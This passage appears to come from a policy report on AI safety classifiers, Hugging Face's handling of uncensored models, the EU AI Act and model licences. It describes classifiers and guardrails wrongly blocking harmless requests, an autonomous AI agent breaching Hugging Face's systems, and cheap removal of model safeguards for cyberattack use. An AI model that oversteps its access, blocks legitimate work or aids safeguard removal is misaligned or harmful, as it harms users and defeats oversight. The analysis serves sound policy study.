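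This is a strict test, since one wrong rule makes the whole list wrong. The average conversation broke about six rules, so a simple block-or-allow decision would probably have been right far more often. The result also depends on how the deployer uses the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied its applicable exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard got 42.3 per cent of the lists right. A company with a complicated policy could do the same, but it would have to run the classifier about 29 times per conversation.

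### Who makes classifiers, and how many people download them

The same few developers appear again and again in recent comparisons.

| Developer | Classifier | Weights (billions) | What it checks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 12 | Meta's 14 categories |
| Google | ShieldGemma (2024) | 2, 9 and 27 | Four categories: sexual content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment |
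| IBM | Granite Guardian 4.1 (2026) | 8 | Preset risks or the deployer's own criteria |
| Nvidia | Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (2025) | 8 | Categories that the deployer can change |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard (2025) | 0.6, 4 and 8 | Nine fixed categories |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | 21 and 117 | The deployer's written policy |
| Ai2 | WildGuard (2024) | 7 | Fixed categories |

IBM released the most recent of these filters in April 2026 (IBM, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, 2026). It accepts both preset risks and custom criteria (Mozilla.ai, *GraniteGuardian*), so the two approaches overlap.

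Developers usually build a classifier by retraining an existing model, which makes it feasible for smaller organisations to produce their own. Nvidia's, for example, is a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, publishes *LionGuard 2*, which is designed for the way people in Singapore write. *TWGuard* (2026) points out that Nvidia and Alibaba trained their classifiers on Mandarin without distinguishing between regions, and presents one adapted to local usage.

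It is hard to say how concentrated classifier use is. Hugging Face shows downloads over the past month on each model's page, but comparable figures are available for only eleven models from three developers.

| Model | Downloads in the past month | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 1,334,225 | 11 June 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 59,013 | 1 June 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 5,595 | 24 August 2026 |
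| SingGuard (eight models together) | 4,359 | 10 July 2026 |

The top three models account for 99.7 per cent of these 1.40 million downloads. That percentage was calculated for this comparison, not taken from a published source, and it doesn't represent the whole field because the count excludes Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Ai2 and Alibaba's larger classifiers. The download figures also cover different months, and SingGuard, from Ant Group's inclusionAI, was less than three weeks old. The top three developers' share would be 100 per cent, because the count includes only three developers.

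IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* gives nearly 36,000 downloads for three older Granite Guardian models, but that appears to be a running total, so it cannot supply the missing monthly figure.

Alibaba's smallest classifier has a striking lead in downloads within this group, probably partly because it runs on very modest hardware. Mozilla.ai's software also uses it by default when a programmer asks for Qwen3Guard without naming a version. As with other small models, automatic tests may account for many of the downloads.

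### Missed harm and wrongly blocked requests

Hu, a researcher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, compared four dedicated classifiers with six general-purpose models instructed to act as classifiers. The tests used about 200 items from each of seven public datasets. Roughly half the items were harmful, so a model could not score well by flagging everything. For the dedicated classifiers, Hu left out one dataset about everyday morality, which they were not made to judge.

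The general-purpose models wrongly flagged 32.9 per cent of the harmless items on average, and all four dedicated classifiers wrongly flagged a smaller share. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of the harmful material and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 per cent. The general-purpose models missed about 19 per cent on average, although that figure includes the morality dataset. ShieldGemma missed so much partly because the datasets cover many harms outside its four categories.

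One of the harmless items was a sentence by someone who had found it hard but freeing to come out to their parents. Two general-purpose models flagged it, including Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 84.8 per cent of all the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 9.8 per cent of the harmless items but missed 54.1 per cent of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

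Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people, because most requests to an ordinary chatbot are harmless. The lowest false-alarm rate in Hu's main results was 5.7 per cent, for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which missed 24.9 per cent of harmful items. If 100 of a service's 10,000 daily requests were harmful, a filter with these rates would block 75 of them and about 564 harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten blocked requests would be harmless.

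The true number would probably be lower, because some of Hu's harmless items come from a dataset of questions that only look dangerous. The test also covered only English and older classifiers. It did not include Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, so it is better evidence of how classifiers fail than of which one to choose now.

### Who can correct a mistake

As with other models, only the developer can change a classifier's official weights, and outsiders mostly suggest edits to the documentation. Alibaba's Qwen team had received nine proposals and comments on the page for the company's most downloaded classifier. Judging by their titles, six were proposed changes to the model card or its labels. The others were a question about categories, a report of a software error and an advertisement for an unrelated model. Qwen's file history for a sister model's official repository listed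 two contributors and eight commits in March 2026.

Outsiders can still retrain their own copies of a classifier, and a repaired classifier is much easier to deploy than a repaired main model. The hospital in the earlier example could replace its classifier without changing its version of R1.

A company without the skills to retrain a classifier can still change how it uses the classifier's verdicts. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a category for politically sensitive topics, which Alibaba defines as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. Qwen3Guard outputs a category with each verdict, so a company that distrusts Alibaba's judgement on politics can program its software to ignore verdicts in that category. Without retraining, though, the company cannot make Qwen3Guard better at telling true statements from false ones.

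Rewriting the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard gives a company more control, but that control is limited. Zhang and colleagues found that models often reacted to keywords without checking who had said them. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that a chatbot supported a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied. A clearer policy might prevent some of these mistakes, but if the fault is in the weights, the company has to retrain its own copy or wait for the developer to fix the model.

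Non-profits and volunteers contribute most clearly by writing and testing policies. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the non-profit Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) has $27 million in funding and backers including OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. ROOST worked with OpenAI for months before gpt-oss-safeguard's release, finding out what developers needed, testing the model and helping to write the instructions.

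ROOST also runs a group for people who use open safety models. According to ROOST's *Model Community*, the group shares sample datasets and test results and passes feedback to the models' developers, and OpenAI was the first developer to join. ROOST's *Open collaboration in action* describes an event where practitioners tried gpt-oss-safeguard in their own systems and built new applications with it.

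Through the same group, OpenAI has published policies for protecting teenagers, and it invites others to adapt, translate and extend them. A policy is ordinary text, so a reviewer can read a proposed change line by line, as a kernel maintainer reads a patch. OpenAI still controls the weights. It promises in *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* to take users' feedback into account in future versions, but it decides what to change.

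### Why a filter works on a service but not at home

A company that hosts a model can enforce its filter because every request and answer passes through its computers. Users may disguise a harmful request, but they cannot switch the filter off. The company can also put a filter around an uncensored model, in which case the filter is the main safeguard.

A person who runs a model at home can leave the classifier out. OpenAI says developers decide "how, if at all" to use gpt-oss-safeguard's conclusions.

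Many people with no wish to misuse a model would still leave out a classifier because it takes up memory and delays each answer. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes that most classifiers need a graphics processor to work at a useful speed and take seconds per check without one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard needs its own data-centre processor, which is more than most models on a home computer require. Alibaba's smallest classifier removes much of that burden, but the user still has to want a filter.

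## Hugging Face and Nvidia: who can remove a model from circulation

A person who runs an uncensored model at home can leave out every filter, so critics now focus on the sites that distribute such models. Hugging Face is the largest of these, with more than 3 million models and 18 million users. It can delete any model from its own servers, though it seldom explains why it deletes one and keeps another. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy the company.

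### What a host controls

Publishing a model on Hugging Face requires an account, and the company decides who may keep one. It also runs the search page and the rankings, so it can make a model harder to find without deleting it. A draft of Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a button for reporting a model and a "not for all audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of a repository. A repository's owner can also require visitors to accept conditions before they can open the files.

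Deleting a repository stops new downloads and breaks any program that fetches the model from that address until someone points the program to another copy. Copies that people saved earlier still work, because Hugging Face has no equivalent of the updates that replaced the backdoored version of xz.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the web apps on its site, because they usually run on its own computers. It could require a filter there, as any company that runs a chatbot can. In July 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics reported in *Unmoderated by Design* that almost none of the Spaces it examined had safeguards. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools produced a fake nude from a simple request, and that only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation. *Hugging Face confronté au problème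 des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children then referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities.

A partner company scans models uploaded to Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can read the result before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scan protects the downloader's computer but does not test which requests a model will answer, so an uncensored model can pass.

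### What the content policy covers

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025. The *Hugging Face Content Policy* page on ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026. Under the policy, Hugging Face can remove content or block access to it, and suspend or close accounts. A user who disagrees can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body.

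Two clauses matter most for uncensored models, and ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes both in full. One prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and the other content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Neither mentions models with their refusal training removed.

The first clause depends on purpose, so a model advertised for breaking into computers seems to fall under it, while the same weights with a neutral description may not. The second could be read much more broadly, since almost any model that writes good code can also write malicious code. Hugging Face clearly does not read it that way, since doing so would require deleting most of the best programming models it hosts.

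Another clause, based on risk instead of purpose, requires users to take appropriate steps before uploading a model to reduce the chance that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals raises that chance, so this clause may be the policy's strongest basis for acting against uncensored models in general. But ConductAtlas describes it as a rule for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

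Hugging Face has also reserved the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, so it could start removing uncensored models without changing its list of prohibited content. ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria or procedure for such decisions, which leaves users to guess what the company might remove.

The policy's origins may explain why it fits these models poorly. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) names consent as a core value, meaning people's consent to what they see and to how others represent them. That principle applies readily to fake images of real people, but a text model that answers every question does not by itself violate anyone's consent, whatever its users do with it. The company also wrote that it preferred to let users and repository owners settle disputes themselves and would step in only when necessary.

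### Two removals

The first removal involved the second-largest redistributor of uncensored models, an account that had published 936 compressed copies according to data 10a Labs collected through early March 2026. The profile and all its models had disappeared from Hugging Face by the time *Uncensored Open-weight Models* was published. 10a Labs does not report whether the company or the owner removed them, or why, so the case does not show that Hugging Face has begun to act against redistributors.

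If nobody replaced the account's copies, the remaining supply would depend even more on the largest redistributor, whose share would rise from 36 to 40 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for copies would rise from about 0.15 to about 0.17.

Hugging Face itself carried out the second removal in early October 2026, when it took down an altered version of a powerful Chinese open-weight model. The altered version's name identified it as being for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker reported the removal in Transformer, a publication about AI, on 11 November. In September, Anthropic had found that the original model wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

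The same uploader still had several other models on the site in November, with descriptions such as "unrestricted". One was another altered version of the same Chinese model, which visitors could download after accepting conditions. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Many of the thousands of other models tagged as uncensored also remained.

If Hugging Face distinguishes between general-purpose and purpose-built models, that would explain why most of these stayed up, but not why it kept others whose makers openly advertised them for cyberattacks. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

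Earlier removals were just as uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that imitated Xi's voice but kept similar ones of Joe Biden's. A co-founder personally made one of those removals and cited the rule against impersonation without consent, which would apply equally to both men. In July 2025, when a reporter sent the company links to models for making sexual deepfakes, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

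These cases suggest that Hugging Face mostly reacts to individual complaints. Its staff could not examine more than 3 million models by hand, but finding the uncensored ones is not the main obstacle. The program that Lin and colleagues built needed only 1,218 known uncensored models and 171 labelled datasets to find thousands more. Hugging Face has full access to its own records and could probably do at least as well, though people would have to remove ordinary base models from the results.

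### Redistributors or producers

10a Labs argues that a host would reduce the supply of uncensored models more by acting on redistributors than on producers. Deleting an original leaves its compressed copies in place, and most application developers want a compressed copy. Far fewer accounts also redistribute models than produce them. 10a Labs' published counts allow a rough comparison of three ways to act.

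| What Hugging Face deletes | Repositories deleted | What remains on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Copies by the three largest redistributors | 4,205 | All 3,471 originals and 3,959 copies |
| Originals by the 22 most active producers | About 1,080 | About 2,400 originals and all 8,164 copies |
| One leading producer's 192 originals and other accounts' copies of them | About 2,000 | About 3,280 originals and 6,400 copies |

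10a Labs is right if the measure is repositories deleted per account. Acting on three redistributors would delete almost four times as many repositories as acting on 22 producers. But it would leave every original on the site, along with an average of 1.1 copies of each, and anyone who wanted a missing copy could make one.

Removal would make a model less convenient to use. This matters because easier installation seems to have increased the number of applications more than extra supply has. Many hobbyists would probably give up or choose another model if they had to do the conversion themselves, but someone with a serious criminal plan has more reason to persist.

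Only the third option would remove whole models from Hugging Face. It requires finding every copy across many accounts, and uploaders do not always record which model they started from. But it needs fewer than half as many deletions as the first option, and would affect only the models the company had decided to remove.

Closing a redistributor's account could also remove a lot of unrelated work. Closing the account of the student who ranks third would delete roughly 70 ordinary models for each uncensored one. Hugging Face could avoid this by deleting only the uncensored models, or by asking the student to leave such models out in future. It could realistically make that kind of informal request to three redistributors but not to more than a thousand producers, which may be the best argument for starting with redistributors.

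### Other sites, new accounts and saved copies

Hugging Face cannot delete models from Ollama, which keeps its own catalogue, or from ModelScope in China. 10a Labs names Ollama as the other main place where copies remain, but did not search ModelScope. Lin and colleagues found about a third of their uncensored models on at least one other site. Developers in China have another reason to use alternatives because the government has blocked Hugging Face there.

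A banned user can also come back under another name. Hugging Face can recognise an exact copy of a file it has deleted, but a fresh conversion of the same model is a different file. The banned user does lose an audience and a reputation, which is a much greater loss for a well-known redistributor than for someone who has published a single model.

The best evidence of what happens after a large removal comes from image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people. It gave the original uploaders short notice. Other users organised an archive, and more than 5,000 of the models soon reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

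That shows how easily a committed community can move models from one host to another, at least when it has warning. Many image models are also small add-ons, much quicker to copy than a large language model. There is no total for the models Civitai removed, so we can't calculate a survival rate from the 5,000 that survived.

No published study appears to have measured how available uncensored models remain after a removal. 10a Labs writes that the 936 deleted copies persist elsewhere but does not count them. The original models probably remain available, because the account had only converted other people's work. It is much less certain that someone else had already compressed each one.

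Researchers could test whether the removal reduced downloads of the affected models. 10a Labs has a list of the 936 repositories from before the removal and could search several sites for other copies of the same models. Downloads would be a better measure than the number of copies, since one popular copy can serve everyone. A fair test would compare downloads of the affected models before and after the removal with downloads of similar models that no host had acted against. The security company ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads of more than 6,000 self-described uncensored models in 30 days, which is enough demand for a real effect to be visible.

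### The cost to lawful users

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves. But he distinguishes this from offering the result to everyone without restriction, and thinks Hugging Face should discuss its policy. He also accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities, according to 蕃新聞's *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the article.

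The developer of the automated tool for removing safeguards claims that most demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody has shown this, and the descriptions of uncensored models more often suggest adult role-play. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, would like users to be able to adapt a model's behaviour without removing nearly all its safeguards.

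In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its internal systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the guardrails on leading closed models blocked the company's analysis of the incident. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company during the analysis.

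This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence that uncensored models should be hosted, because Hugging Face appears to have used the ordinary version of GLM 5.2. For work like this, an open-weight model with moderate refusals may be enough.

A host can also restrict access to a model without deleting it. It could leave uncensored models out of search results, or require people to identify themselves and state a purpose before downloading. These steps would delay security researchers only slightly. But if an approved person republished the files elsewhere, others could download them there without meeting the host's conditions.

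### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion will go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion is for keeping employees. Nvidia was already an investor in Hugging Face and describes itself as the site's largest contributor of open models and data.

Nvidia's chief executive promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the site will stay open to models from every developer and that users will remain free to choose their software, cloud provider and chips. They will not need Nvidia's hardware to build or run models through Hugging Face. Huang also offered Nvidia's help with safety and model evaluation, but did not mention uncensored models or who would set the content policy. His promise to support "every model builder" could, taken literally, include people who remove safeguards.

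Nvidia does not own Hugging Face yet. On 4 December 2026 the deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Huang had left his post on 12 November and resumed it on 1 December, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the changes at Nvidia had not derailed the plan.

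The US Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Reuters reported on 28 October that officials were asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt its rivals. The department declined to comment (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not which questions officials had asked.

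The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. The investigation also covers Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on many supercomputers. That deal raised similar worries about access, and Nvidia made a similar promise to keep the software open. 鲍 points out in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and need not lead to a lawsuit.

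### One owner for the main place of exchange

Supporters of the purchase argue that Hugging Face needs a rich owner. In *Nvidia postQ*, a note for investors, Kyal (2026) expects Hugging Face to get more support and infrastructure to grow. Storing and delivering millions of large files is expensive, and most users pay nothing. According to Huang, Delangue approached Nvidia first. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep the site open, because people who download models from any developer need chips to run them.

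Nvidia has less reason to keep a model available when that model helps sell another company's chips. Nvidia would own Hugging Face, where AMD publishes models tuned to its own hardware and where Alibaba's and Meta's models compete with Nvidia's for users. Nvidia could gain an advantage without deleting anything, by ranking its own models higher in search or making its own chips the default when someone runs a model through the site. Outsiders would find such changes much harder to detect than a missing model.

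Chip makers contributed more to PyTorch after Meta gave up control of it. Ownership by Nvidia could have the opposite effect on Hugging Face, which makes no chips itself, because Nvidia is the largest maker of AI chips. If Yue and Nagle's explanation for PyTorch is right, Nvidia's competitors may put less work into making their products run well with Hugging Face, even if Nvidia keeps every promise.

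Developers can publish the same model on several sites, which limits what any one site's owner can do. A company that distrusts Nvidia could put its weights on ModelScope or its own website. Getting users to follow would be harder, because much software downloads models from Hugging Face automatically.

As the new owner, Nvidia would also decide which uncensored models to remove. It sells to governments and large companies, and might remove more of these models to protect its reputation. It might equally leave them up, since a stricter rule would cost money to enforce and would anger some of the people who publish on the site.

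## The EU AI Act and model licences: who may change safeguards and who answers for it

Laws and licences can impose duties on the people who make and alter models, wherever they publish the files, whereas a host such as Hugging Face controls only its own site. The European Union's AI Act places most of the duties on a model's "provider", normally the original developer. A person who alters the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is very large, and removing or repairing refusals hardly ever requires a change that large.

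### The one-third test

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, but does not specify when somebody who modifies one takes on a provider's duties. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). Its indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes).

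If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how many operations it took to train the original model, the Commission applies a fixed threshold. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in the systemic-risk category. The fixed threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models in that category and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other models.

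The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and can revise the test without new legislation. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers to inspect models and fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, did not delay these powers. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

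### How far a small change falls below the line

Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which makes the threshold 10²⁴. Developers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 7 trillion tokens of text takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Retraining all its weights on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total, takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/20,000 of the threshold. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so only the amount of text matters. The modifier would need more than 2.3 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

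The companies that retrained DeepSeek-R1 did much more work than this, but Microsoft still stayed far below the threshold. DeepSeek's published figures for the model underlying R1, 37 billion weights in use for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and a threshold of 1.1 × 10²⁴. Even if Microsoft's 460,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens, training on each once would take about 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the threshold. Microsoft also had R1 write answers for the training data, but for a model outside the systemic-risk category the Commission counts only compute that directly changes the weights.

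Huawei has not disclosed how long its 1,000 chips ran. If each chip did 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would have needed about four months to reach the threshold.

If Microsoft had been unable to estimate R1's training compute, its threshold would have been 3.3 × 10²² floating-point operations, more than thirty times lower, but its retraining would still have used well below that amount. The test also leaves out most repackagers because they do no training.

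### Reasons for the test, and its weaknesses

The Commission wanted a test that developers could apply without expert help. It expects a modification of this size to change a model noticeably and to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. It also thinks the original developer could not reasonably foresee how the modification would alter the model's systemic risk. The threshold is relative because the same retraining takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat people differently depending on the size of the original model.

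Another aim was to protect people who build on existing models. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission writes that most fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) will stay below the threshold. In the guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. Compute is a much worse proxy for changes to safeguards. Training a model on trillions of tokens of medical text could leave most of its refusals in place, while removing nearly all of them could take a tiny fraction of that compute. If those refusals were the main thing stopping a very capable model from helping with a biological weapon, removing them would add far more to the risk than the medical training would.

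Under the guidelines, the Commission could argue that a person who stripped the refusals from one of the most advanced models had become its provider, because the one-third compute threshold is only "indicative" and the underlying principle covers any significant change in systemic risk. The FAQ, however, says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A person who used less compute than that and relied on the FAQ would have good reason to think that the provider's duties did not apply.

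Many hobbyists may also fall outside the Act because it applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. A person who uploads an altered model with no business purpose may not be a provider, however much compute they used to alter it.

Even if someone who modified a model crossed the threshold and became its new provider, this would have little effect on most models' safeguards. The new provider would have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the added training data. A provider based outside the EU might also need a representative there. None of these duties requires a model to refuse any request, and only providers of systemic-risk models have to assess and reduce the risks.

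### What the original developer still has to do

The Commission treats a model and all its developer's later updates as one model, beginning at the start of the main training run, so the developer's duties continue after release. Those duties depend on the licence and on whether the model is in the systemic-risk category.

| Duty | Other licences | Free and open-source licence | Systemic risk, any licence |
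|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

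To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer can't charge for access, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model.

The last row of the table matters most for safeguards. Developers of systemic-risk models must keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the model is on the market. The Commission makes those who modify a model on a large scale responsible partly because the original developer cannot foresee what they will do. This reasoning implies that the developer should foresee smaller changes, including the removal of refusals, and allow for them before releasing the weights. That is an inference, and the Court of Justice might not agree with it.

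The Commission can order a developer to reduce a model's risks or recall the model, though a recall would not remove saved copies. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers that released models before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek with R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the cut-off, so its duties began immediately.

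A developer remains the provider when it uploads a model to another company's site, so hosting a model does not by itself make Hugging Face answerable for these duties. But if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a release, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider, even if it has not changed the model.

### What the licences forbid

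Developers can also restrict changes through their licences. The terms of five well-known releases from 2025 differ considerably.

| Model | Licence | Does it forbid removing safeguards? | What must people who republish the model pass on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Yes, if the removal is intentional | The licence, including its rules on use |
| Gemma 3 | Google's own | It forbids attempts to get around safety filters | The restrictions on use, as an enforceable condition |
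| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | No | The licence and notices |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | No | The copyright notice and licence text |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | No, but users must obey the law | The licence and notices |

Licence terms can change between generations of a model. Alibaba released the largest Qwen2.5 model under a licence that required very large companies to ask permission, then used Apache 2.0 for Qwen3. Some Chinese developers have since tightened their terms, with new licences that require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

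The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences let people publish an altered version of a model under different terms. Perplexity, Microsoft and Huawei therefore didn't need DeepSeek's permission to change R1's refusals. Meta's rules for Llama 4 allow people to add refusals but not to deliberately remove them.

Meta's and Google's restrictions appear to have had little effect, given how many uncensored Llama models and relicensed Gemma derivatives are in circulation. Neither company is publicly known to have sued anyone for removing safeguards, though they may have complained privately or asked hosts to take models down.

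Meta would find it difficult to sue, because many of the people who alter models use pseudonyms and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights. If it does not, Meta would have to rely on contract law, and a person who downloaded a mislabelled copy from a third party may never have agreed to Meta's terms.

A developer that forbids the removal of safeguards may also lose the EU's open-source exemptions. The Commission accepts proportionate licence terms against dangerous uses, but expects anyone to be free to alter the model without restrictions. A ban on removing refusals restricts how people can alter the model, so it may not be an acceptable safety term. Llama 4 fails the Commission's conditions anyway, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use it.

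### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

Much of the recent US debate has been about which country a model comes from. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report by their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

The chairs examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor programming tool on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but this became public only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.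 Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models.

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare the situation to Huawei's, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment from ZTE. They think models are harder to trace, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into other products.

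The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). They also propose an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models behind a product. The proposed bar on Chinese models would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security had already banned DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies' systems in October (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

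The chairs treat users' ability to alter these models' safeguards as a danger. They write that anyone can strip the safeguards from one Chinese model, which can build complete cyberattacks, for a few thousand dollars of computing. According to the report's figures, as given in Bot Mutiny, the model refused about 95 per cent of requests before the change and between 3 and 6 per cent afterwards. The change cost an estimated $4,400. At the price Ai2 used for Olmo 3, $4,400 buys about 2 × 10²¹ operations. If the model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the change used less than a thousandth of the compute that would make someone a provider in the EU.

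The same access lets an American company strengthen a model's refusals, as Microsoft did with R1. But a company can repair only the faults it finds, and the chairs warn that ordinary tests may miss some. They cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Barring such models from government work would reduce the harm from hidden faults there, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading one and removing its refusals.

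Many of the objections to restrictions date from July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled leading American ones. Nearly 200 start-ups warned that banning Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others signed a letter warning that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models could drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

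Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that his company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to them or to monitor their use. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models. The start-ups, the letter's signatories and Anthropic all have commercial interests in the outcome.

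The start-ups' objection is weaker against the chairs' proposals, which would leave most private companies free to use Chinese models. Firms that do government work would find the models harder to replace the more deeply they had built them into their products. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months.
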